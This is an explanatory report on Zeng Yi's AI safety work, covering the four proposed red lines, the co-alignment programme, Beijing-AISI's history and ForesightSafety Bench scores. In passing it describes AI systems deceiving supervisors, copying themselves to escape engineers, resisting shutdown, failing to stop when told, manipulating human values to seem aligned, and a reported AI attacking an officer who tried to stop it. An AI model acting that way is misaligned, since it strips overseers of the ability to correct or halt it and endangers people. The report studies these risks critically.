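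In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, written for CLAI in 2024 or later, Zeng, Guan and colleagues found this list somewhat ad hoc and tried to give it a theoretical basis. The paper contains the best answer to the orthogonality objection in the centres' work. It distinguishes "constructive" thinking, which trusts AI and works towards symbiosis, from "preventive" thinking, which starts from distrust. The symbiosis principles are constructive and aim to get the AI's inner workings right. Red lines are an external safeguard for when those workings fail, so someone can hope that a superintelligence will be kind and still plan for the possibility that it won't be.

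The authors break a catastrophe into three phases: something triggers a failure, the AI begins to do harm, and the harm spreads. Humans can screen out dangerous triggers, react quickly to failures and slow the spread. From this they derive four red lines:

1. AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight.
2. It must not help anyone to act against masses of people without their consent, for example through mass surveillance or manipulation.
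3. It must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental systems without human authorisation.
4. It must not independently research technologies that endanger humanity or have no clear benefit for it.

They admit that the key terms need work. "Critical decisions" has no operational definition yet, and the second line has an exception for actions with "societal approval", which many governments would claim for their own surveillance. The first line has a bigger problem. Its full wording is that AI "must not possess the capability" to get round human oversight. A superintelligence would almost certainly have that capability, so the line, taken literally, forbids building one, though they do not draw this conclusion.

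The red lines would also change the shutdown case, because a superintelligence that copied itself to escape the engineers would be bypassing oversight, regardless of what "Existence Protection" allows. But Zeng and his co-authors do not say which text takes precedence.

In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, an undated talk that links to the red lines paper, Zeng describes risk prevention as the "passive" first stage and symbiosis as the "active" second stage. He warns that an AI able to evolve by itself might exploit human limitations, change its goal, or deceive and destroy humans without their noticing, and he wants humans to keep "meaningful and sufficient" control. He also argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough, because human values must adapt to a society shared with AI. He expects this adaptation to be harder than aligning AI, because human minds change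 much more slowly than AI does.

### Co-alignment

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned that argument into a research programme in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. The paper has sixteen authors, several of them from the superalignment laboratory. The group starts from a weakness in existing proposals. If a weaker AI supervises a stronger one, for example, the stronger system may deceive its supervisor or see no reason to keep learning from it. In their view, rules imposed from outside do not give an AI any understanding of why harm matters.

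Their alternative runs roughly as follows:

1. While AI is still controllable, developers give it a sense of self. It perceives its own body, accumulates experience, and learns what it can do and how its actions affect others.
2. On this basis it learns to tell itself from others, to infer what they think and want (psychologists call this theory of mind), and to share their feelings. The authors expect moral intuition and then moral reasoning to grow from there, much as human morality may have grown from mammals' care for their young.
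3. From outside, an automated system tests the AI's values, locates and explains any departure from human ones, and corrects it. Humans set red lines and keep the final decision.
4. Developers repeat the cycle as AI and society change, and humans revise their own values in response to what they learn.
5. When AGI and superintelligence arrive, they and humans design shared values together. The authors offer the symbiosis principles as a "very initial design" for this.

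The paper outlines how an AI might become altruistic, with outside checks on whether it has, which was missing in 2023. It also drops any idea that understanding people guarantees kindness, because an AI with a strong theory of mind could use it to deceive and manipulate. The paper therefore calls for both inner empathy and outside oversight.

The paper has no experiment of its own and cites earlier studies as evidence for the inner half. One of them, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), adapts an old Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the study's version, a simple software agent moves around a small grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 0.01 for each step. Some layouts contain a human trapped in a vat. The agent can smash vats, but the environment gives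 it no points for a rescue and no penalty for the damage.

The researchers added one term to the agent's reward that penalises irreversible damage and another that encourages the agent to improve the trapped human's situation. The agent estimates that situation by imagining itself in the same place, which it can do because it was stuck in vats itself during training.

With both the damage penalty and the empathy term, the agent rescued the human in more than 99% of late training episodes in all four layouts with a human, even when this meant a detour. In a simple layout with an empty vat, it left the vat intact 99% of the time, compared with 4% for an agent trained only to reach the goal. An agent with only the damage penalty almost never rescued anyone, and one with only the empathy term almost always smashed the empty vat.

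The experiment shows that designers can make a small agent act altruistically without rewarding rescues directly. Whether the altruism is "intrinsic", as Tong and colleagues call it, is less clear, because they wrote the empathy term into the reward themselves. The agent also could not deceive anyone or rewrite its own goals, so the experiment does not test whether such altruism would survive in a system that could do both.

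The other new element, the demand that human values change too, could make misalignment harder to detect. People need a standard to judge whether an AI is misaligned. If human values are supposed to change as AI develops, a persuasive AI could appear aligned by changing people's values to match its own. Fixed red lines, such as human safety, would catch the worst cases but not gradual changes in what people care about.

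It is also unclear who would make the final decisions. Zeng and colleagues want humans to make them, but see "no reasonable logic" by which superintelligence would keep to conventional human values. Perhaps they mean that human control comes first and joint design later, but they do not explain how the transition would work. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees harmony, and that the whole effort would fail if either humans or AI failed.

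### Back to control

Zeng's recent public remarks have leaned towards controlling AI. According to the Yenching Academy, he ended his November 2025 lecture by saying that AI must be treated as a tool that benefits humanity and ecology, although earlier that day he had said it could become a partner or an adversary. In the discussion, he described what he called a true military case, in which an AI system ordered to eliminate its targets at all costs tried to attack an officer who wanted to stop it. The story closely resembles one that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and later said was a thought experiment, so it should not count as evidence without a source.

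In April 2026 Zeng joined Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on existential risk. Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026), the institute of his fellow speaker Xue Lan, described it as a joint warning by American and Chinese scholars. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, quotes him as saying that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no "practical way" to do it. Zeng was the lead author of the co-alignment paper, which was a year old by then, so he evidently does not regard it as a solution yet. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, according to Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

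## What is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and what does it do?

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a research institute under a Beijing city bureau, and Zeng has led it since it opened in 2024. Its staff test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and some also write reports on global governance. It appeared to want to be China's national AI safety institute, but that role went to a network of other institutions, which Zeng helped to build.

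### Founding, supervision and partners

Several Beijing city bureaus set up the institute on 3 September 2024 with Zeng at its head, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, write that he led it "as of mid-2024". They may mean September, or the city may have chosen him months before the launch, but there is no clear record of a separate appointment. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024), about a seminar held on launch day, lists only his UN and CASIA posts. By 19 September he was signing as the institute's director, in *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024).

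The institute's full Chinese name, 北京前瞻人工智能安全与治理研究院, includes the word 前瞻 (*qianzhan*, "forward-looking"), so some English texts call it the "Beijing Prospective Institute". The usual English name leaves the word out and is shortened to "Beijing-AISI". AISI is the common abbreviation for an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI.

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to a profile from Liu Chao Lab, a psychology group at Beijing Normal University that works with Zeng. The bureau is also responsible for developing the city's industry, so it has an interest in AI's growth as well as its safety. The institute's stated tasks are to build a framework for safety and governance, to connect research with company self-regulation and government oversight, and to do "strategic, forward-looking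 research" on long-term risk. Beijing-AISI's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face says it is also building an evaluation system and safe foundation models. Neither description mentions a budget, or any power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

The academic partners are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua University, Beijing Normal University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The profile also lists six companies, including the AI security start-up RealAI and the AI company Zhongke Wenge. None of the six makes any of the models in the institute's main evaluation, which helps the institute's independence but also means the partnerships give it no inside access to those models.

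### Who works there

Most of the known researchers already worked with Zeng.

| Person | Role at Beijing-AISI | Other posts and earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Kai | Deputy director at the founding | Head of CAICT's AI institute |
| Enmeng Lu | Researcher and report writer | CASIA and CLAI; contributor to the Beijing AI Principles |
| Kang Sun | Researcher | CLAI; co-author of the children's principles |
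| Feifei Zhao | Researcher; co-leads the main evaluation | CASIA and CLAI |
| Dongcheng Zhao | Senior research fellow | CASIA and CLAI |
| Yaodong Yang | Researcher | Head of an AI alignment group at Peking University |

Wei and Yang are the clearest recruits from outside Zeng's centres. The city has given Zeng's group a new name and a new supervisor, but it has not yet created a separate body of researchers, as the author lists of two papers show. *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), apparently an earlier version of Zeng's co-alignment paper, has sixteen authors. Nine of them list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, and seven of those also list CLAI. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the institute's largest evaluation, was published in February 2026. Twenty of its 21 authors list Beijing-AISI, 18 list Zeng's laboratory at CASIA, and only one lists Beijing-AISI alone.

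### The contest to be China's AI safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit. China had no equivalent, and several Chinese groups wanted to become one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the competition through interviews and Chinese documents. Zeng moved early, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, though its members and activities are unclear. Shanghai set up an AI safety and governance laboratory on 8 July, eight weeks before Beijing-AISI opened.

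In a speech at the United Nations later in September, Zeng showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. DigiChina found that a website with almost the same English name had appeared that month, but the site named no people or organisations. In October, Beijing-AISI hosted the UK institute for a meeting. Elmgren and Guest took this meeting and the name "Beijing-AISI" as signs that the Beijing institute was seeking promotion to the national level. It was not yet an obvious choice, though, and their report from that month, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), leaves it out of a table of the five most promising Chinese counterparts, which includes CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI.

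The answer came in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched beside the AI summit in Paris. The association describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, and DigiChina lists eight members:

- BAAI
- CAICT
- CASIA
- the China Center for Information Industry Development
- Peking University
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
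- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

Neither Beijing-AISI nor the new Shanghai laboratory is on the list. That fits Singer and colleagues' view that a network spared the government from picking a winner, since admitting only one of the two institutes would have favoured it over the other.

Singer and colleagues name Zeng as one of four notable figures involved in building CnAISDA, and his home institute, CASIA, is a member. The association's Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the name on his slide five months earlier. He may have known of a plan already under way, or helped to start it. But the association is centred on Tsinghua University, where it has its listed address.

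CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Some of its members test models, but there is little sign that it does so itself. Singer and colleagues say Beijing-AISI functions like a safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to evaluate Chinese models. The comparison is fair for research, but the British and American institutes tested systems under arrangements with the companies that made them, and there is no public sign that Beijing-AISI has such arrangements.

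The institute was still active in 2026, but nothing indicates that it had gained national status. It is not the only tester even in Beijing, because the city's Mentougou district opened a separate centre for security testing, risk assessment and standards in March. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) does not mention Beijing-AISI. CnAISDA's future is also uncertain. Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a world AI organisation proposed by China would replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

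### The superalignment laboratory

Zeng also directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. CASIA leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. In March 2025, Beijing presented it at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, as one of seven city laboratories in a new network on AI safety and governance. The laboratory has more than 50 researchers, according to Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*.

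The laboratory's aims are more ambitious than the institute's. It is meant to find ways to oversee and control superintelligence, and to guide it towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity". Much like Zeng's co-alignment programme, its research plan combines outside supervision of an AI with changes to the AI's internal workings. Zeng's programme depends on giving AI empathy, which helps explain why the laboratory's deputy director, Liu Chao, is a psychologist. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* lists three more core researchers from his university.

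Officially, the laboratory does long-range technical research, while the institute also handles policy and links with industry. In practice, their output is hard to tell apart, since ForesightSafety Bench lists both affiliations for 19 of its 21 authors.

### What the institute tests

The first technical paper under the institute's name appeared on 3 October 2024, a month after the launch, so the research had almost certainly begun earlier. It describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers adjusted about 5% of a model's internal signals while it was running to make it more or less cautious. They tested this on nine models against ten kinds of attack. In another early paper, they found that language models, like people, perform best under moderate stress.

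ForesightSafety Bench is a much larger project. It divides AI safety into 20 areas and 94 specific risks, covering topics including privacy, hate speech, robots, scientific research, eight industries and human extinction. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models from American and Chinese companies, though not every model took every test. They wrote many of the test questions and took others from existing benchmarks. In some areas they asked each question directly and then again with jailbreak techniques. Another AI model usually judged the answers, and the score is the percentage it found unsafe.

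The results differ greatly from one area to the next, as these seven models show (lower is safer):

| Model | Harmful content under jailbreaks | Failing to stop when told | Unsafe robot actions | Catastrophic risk, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 5% | 69.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not reported | 100% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% | 51% | 11.8% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 45.3% | 100% | 65.5% | 36.7% |
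| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 5% | 37.3% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.6% | 33% | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 4.6% | 17% | 68.2% | 67.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the safest model on harmful content but the worst of all 22 at controlling a robot. GPT-5.2 was the best with robots but failed every test of whether it would stop when a human interrupted its task. The team also published an overall safety ranking, which does not show these differences. Claude models from Anthropic, an American company, came first in that ranking. A model from ByteDance, a Chinese company, got the worst score on catastrophic risk. Political bias towards Chinese developers is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Beijing city institute's results.

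The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair. Speciale is a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, and jailbreaks produced harmful content from it almost five times as often as from the original. Tong and colleagues conclude that pushing one ability to the extreme can weaken safety training. That is plausible, but Speciale did better than the original on catastrophic risk, so it did not become less safe in every area.

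### How far to trust the catastrophic-risk scores

The catastrophic-risk test is the closest the institute has come to measuring the dangers Zeng warns about. It covers seven risks, including self-replication, seeking power and resisting shutdown, helping with weapons of mass destruction, and "loss of human agency", which means making people too dependent on AI. In each case the model reads a scenario and answers a question about it, and GPT-4o judges the answer.

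This shows only what a model will write. A model that describes copying itself to another server may be unable to do so, and one that refuses in a questionnaire may behave differently when it has real tools. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026 and may misjudge subtle answers from newer ones. It was one of the 22 models tested, though its score of 61% does not suggest that it favoured itself.

The averages also need to be read with care. On loss of human agency, 17 of the 22 models scored above 80%, which raises their averages even if they did well on graver risks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94% on loss of human agency but only 10% on self-replication. Encouraging dependence is harmful, but few people would consider it as serious as an AI copying itself without permission.

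Newer models from the same company usually did better, meaning they scored lower. OpenAI's score fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 15% for GPT-5.2, and Google's from 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 28% for Gemini 3 Flash, while ByteDance's rose slightly. Tong and colleagues nevertheless write that catastrophic risks such as power-seeking grow non-linearly with autonomy. Their published results cannot support this claim, because they compare how different models answer questions and do not vary how much autonomy a model has.

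Some of the other tests are weaker. The team used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to measure whether models are safe without close supervision. GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both had a violation rate of 75.8%, and it is unclear what counts as a violation. The test of social behaviour has only 140 cases across seven risks and penalises bluffing and feints, including in game-like contests where misleading an opponent may be part of the task. The results on whether models stop when told, and on robots, are more useful because unsafe responses are easier to recognise in those tests.

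### Representing China, or a wider group

Most of the institute's known technical work is evaluation, but its clearest influence so far is in international discussions. There is no public sign that a developer has changed a model, or a regulator has acted, because of its tests. But its staff have drafted two reports for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation with close ties to the Chinese government.

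Zeng leads the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, his long-standing collaborator in Cambridge. The conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) listed them both in July 2025. That November, the two also launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net, at a meeting of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which works mainly with countries in China's Belt and Road programme. In a joint statement, the co-chairs call on researchers to warn of risks, inform policy, listen to the public and keep a long-term view. The statement does not mention superintelligence or extinction, or propose any limits on AI. Of the network's 30 expert members, 22 work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, including Wei, Yang and Liu.

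The first World Internet Conference report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, followed in December 2025. Its writers included Zeng, Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, who had worked together on a comparison of AI principles in 2019. The report cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the rise probably reflects greater press attention. The report calls for a global system centred on the UN and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". These positions are close to those of Chinese diplomacy, which makes the report look more like representation of China than independent research, even though experts from Britain, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere contributed.

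The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more technical. Published in November, it assesses how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Unlike Zeng's AGILE Index, the report does not rank countries. It also leaves out military AI, although Zeng had asked the UN Security Council in 2023 to keep AI weapons under human control.

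The writers treat crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing risks, and say the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Nine months earlier, Tong and colleagues had written that dangerous tendencies could be "reliably elicited" in tests, and Zeng and Lu worked on both texts. The milder wording may reflect the range of contributors, who came from companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as from safety groups. Even so, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the writers call for tests of dangerous capabilities before release, limits set in advance, and a way for humans to take over or shut the system down.
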